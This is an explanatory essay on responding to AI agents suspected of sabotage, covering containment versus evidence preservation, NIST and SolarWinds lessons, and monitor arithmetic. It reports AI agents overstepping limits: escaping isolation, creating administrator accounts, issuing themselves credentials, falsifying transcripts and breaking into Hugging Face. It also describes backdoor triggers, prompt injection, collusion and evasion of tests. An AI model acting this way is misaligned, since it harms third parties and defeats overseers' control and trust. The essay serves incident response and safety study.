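# Investigating or Containing a Deployed AI Model Suspected of Sabotage

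## The choice responders face

AI incident response is the work of limiting, explaining and repairing harm after a deployed AI system does something its operators did not intend. Some responses begin with a suspicion that the model itself has damaged the work people gave it, because somebody tampered with it or because of something it picked up in training. Responders then have to stop the harm and find out what happened, and each task can interfere with the other. Security teams face the same conflict in ordinary break-ins, but AI makes it worse. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents explains that responders can find a conventional fault in a line of code and test it again, whereas a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day.

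In a hypothetical case, a payments company rents a coding agent, a language model that can read and change software on its own, from an AI developer. About sixty copies of it work on the company's code at any time. An engineer notices that the login service no longer rejects expired sessions. One copy of the agent made the change nineteen days earlier while repairing an unreliable test, and described it in the change log as a tidy-up. A second copy reviewed the change, and a busy human approved it. Nobody knows whether an outsider has exploited the flaw, or whether there are other flaws like it.

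The most mundane explanation is that the agent made a mistake. It had to make a failing test pass, and removing the check made it pass. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such overeagerness in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which at times took risky actions without asking permission. Another possibility is that an attacker planted instructions in a bug report that the agent read, which is known as prompt injection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a similar incident in which the official channel for Amazon's Q coding extension distributed a destructive instruction to agents. The instruction failed because of a syntax error.

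The other two explanations concern the model's training. Somebody may have slipped examples into the training data that taught the model to weaken checks of this kind. Anthropic has safeguards against such poisoning but wrote in the same report that it cannot definitively rule it out. Or training may have left the model with aims that the company does not share. This idea is not far-fetched, since Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models covertly changing code in simulated workplaces, but a simulation built to provoke bad behaviour does not show how often it happens in ordinary work. Anthropic considered the chance that Opus 4.6 has a consistent, dangerous hidden goal very low. It called its case somewhat weaker against misbehaviour confined to narrow situations, which would include a single odd change to a login service.

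The engineer cannot choose among these by looking at the change. Matsuoka lists six routes to an incident of this general kind, from altered weights to plain malware in an agent's software package, and notes that all of them can leave the same trace of tool calls but need different evidence and remedies. There may also be no single cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into faults of the system, conditions around it, and errors in how the agent read its task or acted on it, and expect a chain running through all of these. Their example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025 that made the model flatter its users. Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI concluded only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

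### What a deployed agent consists of

"The model" is a loose name for the system the payments company is running, which has several parts. The weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes with every task. The scaffolding, or harness, is ordinary code that assembles the model's input and carries its output to tools, which let the agent edit files, run tests and send messages. Credentials, meaning keys and passwords, determine which files and servers the agent can reach. Memory holds notes and documents that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. Matsuoka's formal description of one running agent has ten components, the first of which is the weights.

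The cause can lie in any of these parts. A planted note in shared memory affects the copies that retrieve it, and a bad plug-in affects the copies that load it. A flaw in the weights is present in all sixty copies and in every copy that the developer's other customers run. The amount of harm depends heavily on the credentials. Matsuoka notes that a model with malicious behaviour trained into it may be inert if it has no access to anything. Even without such behaviour, a model that is easily manipulated can do a great deal of damage if it has too many permissions.

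The parts also belong to different organisations. The company has the prompts, the memory, the credentials and at least some of the transcripts, each of which records the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs of one agent run. The developer has the weights and the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls the company's position "grey-box" access and considers it both the most common position and the one from which people most often first notice an incident. So the company that sees the damage usually cannot inspect the suspect model, the exact version whose behaviour is in question.

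### Sabotage, backdoors and collusion

Sabotage is action by a model that damages or undermines the work, systems or oversight of those it serves, whatever the cause. The definition covers any cause because responders have to act before they know the cause. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. That usage suits a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it is less useful to an engineer dealing with a broken login check, who would have to determine the model's motive before knowing whether the word applied.

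A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Matsuoka writes the general idea as a rule with two branches, which in simplified notation is:

$$P(a \mid s)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{harmful}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\ P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the agent's next action and *s* is the whole situation in which it acts: the conversation, the surroundings (such as a retrieved document), the memory and the state of the harness. *T* is the trigger, which equals 1 when its condition holds. The condition can be a secret password, a date, a combination of ordinary terms, the presence of a certain tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence of innocence, because someone who gives the payments company's agent a hundred routine tasks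 will almost certainly sample the formula's lower branch every time.

Strictly, the rule describes the whole agent, because a poisoned memory record or a doctored plug-in can produce the same switch while the model's weights stay clean. Matsuoka asks anyone who calls such a thing a backdoor to say where it is. Without that qualification, "backdoor" is best used only for one in the model itself.

Collusion is unsanctioned cooperation between agents, or copies of one model, against the instructions they were given. It can involve many agents at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board during an OpenAI test that should have kept them apart. In the invented case, suspicion falls on the second copy, which reviewed the change and let it through. But two copies of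 one model share their weights and therefore their blind spots, so the reviewer may have missed the problem for the same reason that the author created it, without any communication between them.

### Two aims

Containment means measures that stop or limit harm now, such as revoking credentials, pausing agents or withdrawing a model. One argument for it is that harm can spread faster than people can respond. Sixty copies that change code all day can open a second security hole while people are still discussing the first, and Microsoft warns that one gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees any. Containment also doesn't require a diagnosis. Matsuoka would begin by revoking the agents' credentials and blocking their outgoing connections, because those steps work even when the trigger and location of the fault are unknown.

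Preservation means saving the model, its records and its surroundings unaltered for later examination. Without it, responders have to guess at the cause they are trying to fix. If the cause was a note in shared memory, a replacement model will read the same note. If the cause is in the weights, the developer's other customers are exposed too, and the proof they need may be in records that the company is about to clear. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that operators rarely save the exact text assembled for the model at each step or the internal activity it set off, both of which exist only briefly.

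Another reason to be careful concerns the field more than the company. Matsuoka found no forensic confirmation, in the public record up to 5 August 2026, of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model, although researchers have built many on purpose. If the payments company has found a real one, a hasty clean-up could destroy the first known example outside research.

### Why "preserve or retrain" is partly a false choice

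Two repairs act on the model directly. Rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier version. Retraining means further training, or training again from an earlier checkpoint, to remove the unwanted behaviour. Neither has to destroy evidence, because whoever holds the file of model weights can copy it exactly. They can also record the file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, so that a later examiner can check that nothing has changed. The developer can immediately replace the suspect model with an earlier version, start retraining one copy and store another securely. If the retraining fails to remove a backdoor, as ordinary safety training sometimes does, the original is still there to study.

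Some practical guidance already combines containment and investigation in one step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, tells responders to revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queued work, snapshot the agent's isolated workspaces, and keep its logs, conversation history and memory. These steps don't require responders to leave a dangerous agent running.

Copying the weights only partly resolves the choice, though, because it preserves just one component. The copy does not include the poisoned bug report or the contents of memory nineteen days ago. The payments company also cannot make the copy itself. It depends on a developer who, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, may update a hosted model without telling anyone. The company can cut the credentials and the developer can save the weights, but if they have never agreed who calls whom, one of those steps may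 not happen. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues for setting out the steps in advance, from pause and notification to containment and evidence, and dividing responsibility for them between laboratory and vendor. Such plans are probably still scarce. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts which investments in AI security would be most cost-effective, incident response frameworks and playbooks came third.

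### Where the conflict is real

Copying files does not remove the choice between investigating and containing an agent that is still running. The payments company might learn a lot by letting the sixty copies run for a day and recording everything they do. The recordings could show which task triggers the behaviour, whether other copies do the same, and whether an outside party is sending instructions. But waiting would put customers at risk, because the login service protects their accounts. Any restriction that protects them also changes the conditions that produced the behaviour. If the trigger depends on a certain tool or permission, removing it may make the behaviour disappear before anyone understands it.

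Investigators can learn very little from a saved model without running it. They can compare its files, but to see how it handles a bug report they must give it one, usually with working tools attached. They would do this in an isolated environment, but such environments have failed before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. In all four, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. An investigator's test environment could fail in the same way while running a model already suspected of sabotage.

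Locking the model away avoids that danger but limits what investigators can learn. After its July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model chiefly responsible and barred its own researchers from accessing it. METR's investigators, who had come in to study the agents' behaviour, therefore could not question the model and had to work from records. This is a defensible choice for a model that has just broken into another company, but it leaves some explanations untested, because a transcript records what an agent did once and cannot show what it would have done under different instructions.

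The remaining conflict is over people, time and computing power. Most of the engineers who understand the model well enough to investigate it are also the ones who would repair it. Reading the records is expensive. METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Restrictions also slow other work. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising OpenAI's response, noted that strict controls during the investigation slowed the company's research. The payments company would face pressure sooner and from more directions, because pausing the coding agent would leave work unfinished and time spent on the old model would delay its replacement.

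### Where the evidence comes from

The best-documented cases come from testing, not customer deployment. According to OpenAI, the July incident arose in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, and a research model that never left the company drove most of it. Anthropic's four cases also arose in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case from such an evaluation, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

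The evidence closest to ordinary use is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

These differences limit what anyone can infer about the payments company's case. The models in the cybersecurity tests were told to attack something, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a coding agent doing ordinary work will misbehave. They are better evidence of how much material an investigation has to cover and how easily a supposed boundary fails. Even in investigating, OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage because they were examining their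 own models and held both the weights and a large store of transcripts. In the hypothetical case, the weights and transcripts are split between two firms whose contract may not mention investigations, and the login service has to stay up.

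## What malware and intrusion response teaches

Computer-security teams have long dealt with machines that are doing harm and also hold the evidence of how the harm started. They developed their methods for malware (hostile software) and human intruders. The payments company in the hypothetical case can borrow much from these methods, although a suspect model differs from a virus in ways that affect the investigation.

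### The NIST guide

A common starting point is the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61r2), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2012. It divides incident response into four phases. During preparation, an organisation trains a response team and assembles its tools. During detection and analysis, the team establishes whether an incident has occurred and how far it extends. The third phase combines containment, eradication (removing the cause and everything it left behind) and recovery of normal service. In the fourth, the team reports on what happened and reviews its own performance. The phases overlap in practice, because a team cleaning one infected machine may discover another and have to return to analysis.

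The conflict between stopping harm and investigating it comes up in the third phase. NIST holds that most incidents need containment, partly because it buys time to design a proper repair, and asks organisations to settle on a strategy for each major type of incident in advance. It lists six criteria:

- the potential damage or theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the need to keep services available
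- the time and resources the strategy would take
- whether it would contain the incident fully or only in part
- how long the solution has to last

There is no formula for combining these considerations, and they conflict in the payments company's case. Letting the agents read code but not change it would keep some of the service and most of the evidence, but it would do nothing about flaws the agents have already introduced.

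The guide's checklist puts acquiring and preserving evidence before containment, although NIST adds that handlers don't have to follow the exact order. Saving evidence early matters because administrators who try to help often alter the machine by accident. An early snapshot may therefore do more to identify the problem than most other first steps. But NIST also says that most malware incidents don't merit formal evidence collection. Wiping a laptop is usually enough if it has caught a familiar virus, but the payments company can't do the same while the cause is unknown.

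Some organisations prefer to watch an attacker for a while, so they divert the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attacker can do little damage. NIST advises these organisations to consult their lawyers first and not to monitor the attacker in any other way. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its machines against somebody else. The attacker may also gain further access during the delay.

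Containment can also cause damage. In NIST's example, a malicious program on an infected computer regularly signals another machine and waits for a reply. When a handler disconnects the computer from the network, the next signal gets no reply, so the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the hard drive. The handler has stopped the malware from spreading but lost the evidence and everything else on the disk.

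*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2012 guide in April 2025. It omits most of the step-by-step instruction because the details now change too often and vary too much between technologies for one fixed document to cover. It also replaces the old guide's four phases with six functions from NIST's wider security framework. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, while detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. The old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams should share what they learn as they go, without waiting for a final review.

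The revision did not settle the conflict. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and repeat the warning that deliberate delay can be dangerous. They also suggest that organisations consider authorising outside providers to contain certain incidents automatically. Such a clause in the payments company's contract would let the AI developer suspend the coding agents at three in the morning without first finding somebody to approve it.

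### Saving first what vanishes first

Evidence on a running computer disappears at different speeds. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) ranks it in an "order of volatility" that starts with the processor's short-term storage, then the computer's memory and its tables of running programs and network routes. Temporary files come next, followed by the disk, logs on other machines, the physical layout of the network and archived backups. Responders should collect evidence in that order, because the contents of memory may be gone in a minute while a backup tape will still be there next month. For the same reason, they should collect everything before analysing any of it, and leave the machine on until they have finished collecting.

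NIST's companion guide on forensics, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86; Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), recommends collecting data on network connections and login sessions before memory, because connections time out. It stresses the need to decide quickly whether to collect such data, since switching a machine off, or even disconnecting it, can permanently lose important information. For example, if someone has just encrypted some files, the computer's memory may still hold data an examiner could use to work out the password.

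Every action an examiner takes on a live machine changes something on it, including copying its memory. An intruder may also have installed a rootkit, software that alters the operating system to hide itself, in which case the machine may report false information. Kent and colleagues therefore recommend running trusted tools from write-protected media, but acknowledge that even those can receive false data from a thoroughly compromised system.

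Turning the machine off can also alter evidence. A normal shutdown deletes temporary files and can prompt malware to remove its own traces. Pulling out the power cord avoids both but may corrupt open files.

The guides differ on when to disconnect a machine from the network. Brezinski and Killalea tell responders to remove "external avenues for change" before they start collecting evidence, though they warn that this may set off a "deadman switch" that wipes it. The 2012 NIST checklist puts evidence before containment. The right order probably depends on what is happening. If somebody is deleting files remotely, the machine should be disconnected at once, but if the only clue is an open connection to an unknown address, it is worth recording the connection before breaking it.

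Copying a disk is more routine. An ordinary backup copies only the files that a user could see, whereas a forensic image copies every bit, including remnants of deleted files. In the procedure Kent and colleagues describe, the examiner connects the disk through a write-blocker, which prevents the computer from changing it, and computes the disk's hash. The examiner then makes the image, checks that its hash matches, and hashes the original again to show that the copying did not alter it. The examiner keeps one copy as the master and uses a second for daily work. This procedure doesn't work properly on a whole disk that is still in use, because its contents change during the copying. Taking an important system offline for several hours to get a clean image can be expensive.

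Once responders have a copy of the malware, they can run it where it can do no harm. NIST recommends keeping spare computers or virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for this purpose, and wiping the laptop used for such work before the next incident. The advantage of a virtual machine is that an analyst can save its state, start the malware, and record which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact. The analyst can then restore the saved state and try again with one thing changed, such as the date. Some malware checks for signs of a virtual machine and does nothing if it finds them, but a skilled analyst can often find that check in the program's instructions and disable it.

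### Evicting an intruder too early

An intruder who has been inside a network for months may have several ways back in, such as stolen passwords, extra accounts, or hidden programs on machines that nobody has examined. If responders close the one route they have found, the intruder learns that they are looking and can come back by another route with different tools. The signs that exposed the first tools may not reveal the new ones. This is a reason to find all the routes first and close them together. Kent and colleagues note that even switching on extra logging after an incident may alert the attacker.

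Choosing when to act is difficult. *The Forgotten Factor* (2023), a paper on the subject by the security company WithSecure, describes the skill as rare and hard to teach to new responders. Much of its advice is for major incidents, because applying the same care to everyday ones would be inefficient.

Waiting lets the harm continue. Responders wait so they can find the intruder's other routes, but until they find them, they may not see what the intruder is doing through them. Watching can also turn into an attempt to identify the attacker, which NIST considers time-consuming and often futile compared with limiting the damage. If the intruder has only one stolen password, the delay gains nothing, though responders rarely know at the start whether this is the case. Nelson and colleagues still insist on a thorough search for other affected machines, because a superficial one can let the incident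 continue elsewhere indefinitely.

### The SolarWinds directive

In late 2020 the US government faced this problem across many networks at once. Intruders had inserted malicious code into several versions of Orion, a SolarWinds program that federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The security firm FireEye, quoted in SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*, rated the intruders' efforts to avoid detection among the best it had observed.

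The response began on 13 December 2020 with *ED 21-01*, an emergency directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to federal civilian agencies. Agencies with trained staff and the right tools at hand had to take forensic images of their Orion machines and search their stored network traffic before disconnecting the machines. Agencies without that expertise had to disconnect the machines or switch them off immediately. Every agency had to report by noon the next day.

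CISA later explained what it meant by "disconnected". If an agency could collect forensic images, or was looking for a contractor who could, it should take the machine off the network but leave it switched on. Otherwise, it should switch the machine off. Leaving the power on preserves the contents of memory, and removing the network connection cuts off the intruder's remote control. Responders can therefore decide how to stop the harm separately from whether to stop the machine, although this does not solve the problem of the deadman switch.

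The agencies were not allowed to leave Orion running to watch the intruders, but evicting them completely took longer. The original directive told agencies to rebuild machines and reset passwords only after removing all the accounts and footholds that the intruders controlled. This sequence makes sense because an intruder who is still inside can steal the new passwords too. On 6 January 2021, CISA told agencies with evidence of further intrusion to keep the affected machines disconnected and not to rebuild them without consulting CISA. It had evidence that the same intruders had also used entry routes unrelated to Orion, so removing Orion would not necessarily have removed them.

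On 22 April 2021 CISA ordered the agencies with evidence of further intrusion to carry out "pre-eviction" instructions, followed by eviction instructions if they found more hostile activity. It sent the details directly to those agencies and set a deadline of 16 July, seven months after the first containment measures, which had taken about a day.

The directive is good evidence of what experienced responders considered prudent. It is weaker evidence that the approach worked, because it includes no count of the agencies that managed to take forensic images in time and no example of an agency where early eviction let the intruders back in. The risk of premature eviction is plausible and consistent with CISA's caution, but the SolarWinds documents do not show how often early eviction lets intruders return.

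### Where the comparison with models holds

SolarWinds is a closer parallel to the payments company's case than an ordinary virus, because the victims were harmed through a product they had not made and could not repair. Federal agencies had to wait for a new version of Orion, much as the payments company would have to wait for its AI developer. CISA also required each agency to list its systems hosted by outside providers and contact those providers itself. A company that rents AI agents would need a similar list, including the exact model version behind each agent.

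The rule of copying evidence before changing anything also applies to AI models, and it is easier to follow for the weights. Weights normally stay the same while a model answers requests, so the developer can copy them with the model still in service, which an examiner cannot do with a disk in use. The short-lived evidence is in the system around the model, such as the agent's working files. The harness may delete those files when a task ends, so stopping the agent in an orderly way could destroy evidence, just as an orderly shutdown of a computer can.

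Isolation carries over too, since responders can cut off an agent's credentials and connections without first diagnosing the problem. NIST's warning that disconnection may not end the damage also applies, though usually for more ordinary reasons than a deadman switch. The faulty login code will keep accepting expired sessions after every agent has stopped. An agent that loses one tool halfway through a task may also try to finish by other means, as Anthropic has seen Claude do.

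How far the worry about premature eviction applies depends on who the adversary is. If an outsider planted instructions in a bug report, it applies in full, because the outsider can write another report after the company deletes the first. If the cause is in the weights, the model does not learn from being caught as a person would, since its weights stay the same, but its running copies can still react to what they read. The company's sixty agents read its bug tracker, so the agents under investigation could see a ticket headed "possible sabotage by coding agent" and pass the news on through shared memory. NIST advises teams to restrict access to incident records and to have ways of communicating in person or on paper. It wrote that advice for cases where human intruders might be reading the company's email, but it suits this case just as well.

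### Where it weakens

Malware will usually do the same thing each time an analyst restores a virtual machine to the same state and runs it. A language model may not, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the suspect model removes a security check in one run out of a hundred, even under the right conditions. The chance of seeing nothing wrong in a hundred runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A hundred clean runs therefore give an analyst much less reason to stop testing a model than to stop testing a malware sample.

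Weights are also much harder to read than code. CISA could give agencies the name and hash of a malicious file so they could search for it. The hash of a model's weights identifies the version, but it can't show whether that version is harmful, and any further training changes the hash. After SolarWinds repaired Orion, the National Security Agency examined the new version and verified that the known malicious code was gone. Researchers can examine a model's weights, but no method yet gives that kind of assurance after retraining. There may be no separate malicious part to remove, because the numbers that produce the bad behaviour may also help the model write good code.

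Even for Orion, the assurance was limited because the intruders had long had access to the system SolarWinds used to build the program. CISA warned that they might know of unrelated flaws that the repair would not fix. A developer that finds poisoned examples in its training data has a similar problem. Removing those examples and retraining deals with the poisoning it has found, but whoever added them may have added others.

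An isolated laboratory is also less dependable for studying a model than for studying malware. A model may detect that it is being tested, as some malware does, and behave well until the test ends. An analyst can look for the check in malware and disable it, but a model may have no single check to find. Making the test more realistic, with a real code repository and working credentials, also gives the model more to damage if the isolation fails.

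## Deciding in the first hours whether to stop, restrict or watch

The payments company has to decide what its coding agents may do in the next hour, long before anyone knows why one of them removed the login check. Switching them all off is one option among several, and the options differ in how much harm they stop and how they affect the evidence.

### From watching to withdrawal

| Measure | What it stops | What continues | What evidence it costs |
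|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, with extra recording | Nothing | All the agents' work, good and bad | Little at first, though running agents go on overwriting files and memory |
| Remove tools or network access | Actions that need those tools, and traffic to and from outsiders | The agents' other work, and messages between them | How the agents would have used the missing tools, and any behaviour that depends on them |
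| Revoke credentials | Access to the company's servers and data | Work inside the agents' own workspaces | Where the agents would have gone next, although logs still show refused attempts |
| Pause the affected agents | Everything those agents do | Other copies of the model, and flaws already in the code | All later behaviour, plus temporary files if the harness deletes them |
| Withdraw the model everywhere | Every copy the developer controls | Damage already done, and models trained from the suspect model | New cases from other customers |

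Watching is only useful if somebody reads the recordings while there is still time to act on them. It can also lose more evidence than freezing an agent mid-task with its workspace intact, because an agent that keeps running can change the files and shared memory that investigators will want. Some agents in OpenAI's July incident also falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The company can restrict one agent without restricting the others. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for corporate security, gives the example of SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports that asks for a confidential strategy document. The agent and the person who prompted it both hold valid certificates, so the ordinary access check allows the request. A second check compares the document with that person's work and finds no connection. If the logs also show an attempt to copy data out, the system can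 revoke some or all of the agent's access, and in some cases only the security team can restore it.

Partial restrictions leave gaps, however. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which some agents can only draft text while others can run commands. The drafting agents can't damage anything directly, but they can pass a planted instruction to the agents that run commands. If the payments company takes tools away from half its agents, it should also stop that half from writing to shared memory.

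Revoking an agent's known credentials may not remove its access, because a capable agent may have created others. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Agents running on a different internal model had also found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. When agents can do this, responders have to replace the keys that certify credentials as well as cancel the credentials they know about.

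Only the developer can withdraw the model everywhere, and doing so interrupts customers whose agents have caused no problems. One removed login check at one company is weak grounds for withdrawal, since the cause may be a single bug report with malicious instructions planted in it. If two unconnected customers reported the same kind of change, the cause would be much more likely to lie in the model's weights, and the case for withdrawal would be stronger.

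### When a pause is worth its cost

A little arithmetic helps with the choice between watching and pausing. Let *p* be the chance that the suspicion is true and *h* the harm the agents do per hour if it is. Pausing costs *c* per hour in lost work. Watching teaches the investigators something worth *v* per hour, which they give up if they pause. An hour of watching therefore costs *ph* on average and returns *v*, while an hour's pause costs *c*. Pausing is better when

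$$ph > c + v$$

Suppose the harm would be $2 million an hour, the pause would cost $50,000 an hour and the lessons would be worth $100,000 an hour. The threshold is then (50,000 + 100,000) / 2,000,000, or 7.5 per cent. The company should use the chance that the agents are still doing damage for any reason as its *p*, rather than the much smaller chance of deliberate sabotage.

An alarm alone may not make sabotage even 7.5 per cent likely. Suppose the first sign of trouble is an alert from a monitor, a program that reads transcripts and flags any that look wrong. The monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a million runs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless runs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alerts, or about 0.9 per cent, are genuine. The expected harm is then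 about $19,000 an hour, far less than the $150,000 cost of pausing.

The answer changes if a second, independent monitor with the same accuracy also flags the run. About 90 of the harmful runs and about 100 of the harmless ones set off both monitors, so a run flagged by both has a 47 per cent chance of being harmful. The expected harm is now about $950,000 an hour, so pausing is clearly right.

The starting estimate of how often runs are harmful matters as much as the monitors. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a single alert would justify a pause. The payments company has stronger grounds for suspicion than an alert, because it has the altered code.

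Two alerts are seldom independent. If both monitors are language models with similar training, an odd but innocent change may set off both. If half of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, the chance of sabotage after two alerts is about 1.8 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if their false alarms were independent. With these numbers, the second alert justifies a pause only if fewer than about 11 per cent of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second. An engineer reading the code, or a network log showing an unexpected connection, would probably add more evidence than another model reading the same transcript.

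The average harm can also mislead. An average of $2 million could mean that nearly every bad hour costs $1 million and one in a thousand costs $1 billion. The payments company has no data on how often the billion-dollar hours happen. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the average rises to about $11 million and the threshold falls to 1.4 per cent. A company that would go bankrupt after a billion-dollar loss also can't make up for it with many cheap hours. For harms that large, it makes more sense to decide beforehand that certain actions, such as an agent interfering with backups, will trigger a pause whatever the estimate of *p*.

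The formula also leaves out the options between watching and pausing. Suppose the company lets the agents read code but not change it, and that this prevents 90 per cent of the harm but costs $20,000 an hour in lost work and gives up information worth $30,000 an hour. The restriction is better than watching once *p* exceeds 2.8 per cent. A full pause would prevent the other 10 per cent of the harm for another $100,000 an hour, which is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 50 per cent. So even after two independent alerts, the restriction would be slightly better than the pause. But if the restriction prevents only half the harm, the full pause is better once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. Responders can easily overestimate how well a restriction will hold, as OpenAI's responders did in July 2026.

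### OpenAI's response, June to July 2026

OpenAI's incident happened during testing, so pausing was less disruptive than it would be for a company whose customers depended on the agents. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through a known weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. They used it to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that by late May an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.

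On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Their reasoning isn't on record, but an alert about hacking during a hacking test could easily look like a false alarm. But the agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they spent the following week consolidating it.

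The evaluation ran for eight more days. OpenAI describes no study of the agents during that time, so the delay seems to have produced almost no knowledge, which puts *v* close to zero. A pause would probably have done little harm, because the company could have run the evaluation again later. When waiting teaches little and pausing does little harm, even a slim chance of serious harm from continuing justifies stopping. This is easier to see in hindsight, which is also how OpenAI concluded that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

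Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. On July 5, responders found unauthorised accounts and software. They contained the problem and kept the evidence by taking the service offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running less than six hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

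During the pause of about two days, OpenAI learned how the agents had become administrators, but not why agents that were supposed to work alone were talking to one another. The leaders of the July 5 response did not realise there was a message board, although other staff had seen signs of it in late May and again on June 27. Rebuilding the service then cleared the board. The preserved storage presumably still held the messages, but the response leaders did not know to look for them. A longer pause would have been useful only if somebody had put together what different staff had seen.

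The new restrictions held for about a day. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, the agents got back on the internet by a route the repairs had not closed, and they set up a new message board later that day. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier messages and internet access. The responders had repaired the service, but the model still tended to look for ways around the restrictions.

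Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. The harm clearly varied from hour to hour, and a responder who had planned to reassess the next morning would have been too late.

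Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so the company was not choosing to watch during the twelve days from July 7 to July 19. Its monitors for written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to contain the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. By then the company had closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

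At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity by internal accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They spent some of the intervening five and a half hours tracing the activity to ExploitGym, which they had to do to know which runs to stop. But by 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. A broad pause soon after the alert would have been much better. It would have delayed research by some hours, but responders could probably have traced the cause just as well from the logs.

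In the early hours of July 20, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. That day they also blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut off the research environment's outgoing connections. They copied the files that the agents had stored on an outside platform before removing them, and found Hugging Face credentials in the copies. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This discovery, arguably the most important of the response, came from preserved files rather than from leaving agents running.

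By July 23 OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked their weights. On July 25 it stopped all remaining training and use of the model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it, but it missed a checkpoint, which it found and shut down on July 29. OpenAI describes no experiments on the model in those days that would explain the gap between containing the evaluation and stopping the training. It may have spent much of that time finding every copy. Because the weights were locked, METR's investigators could not question the model afterwards. That is a reason to plan controlled access to a saved copy, not to leave the original in use.

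### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

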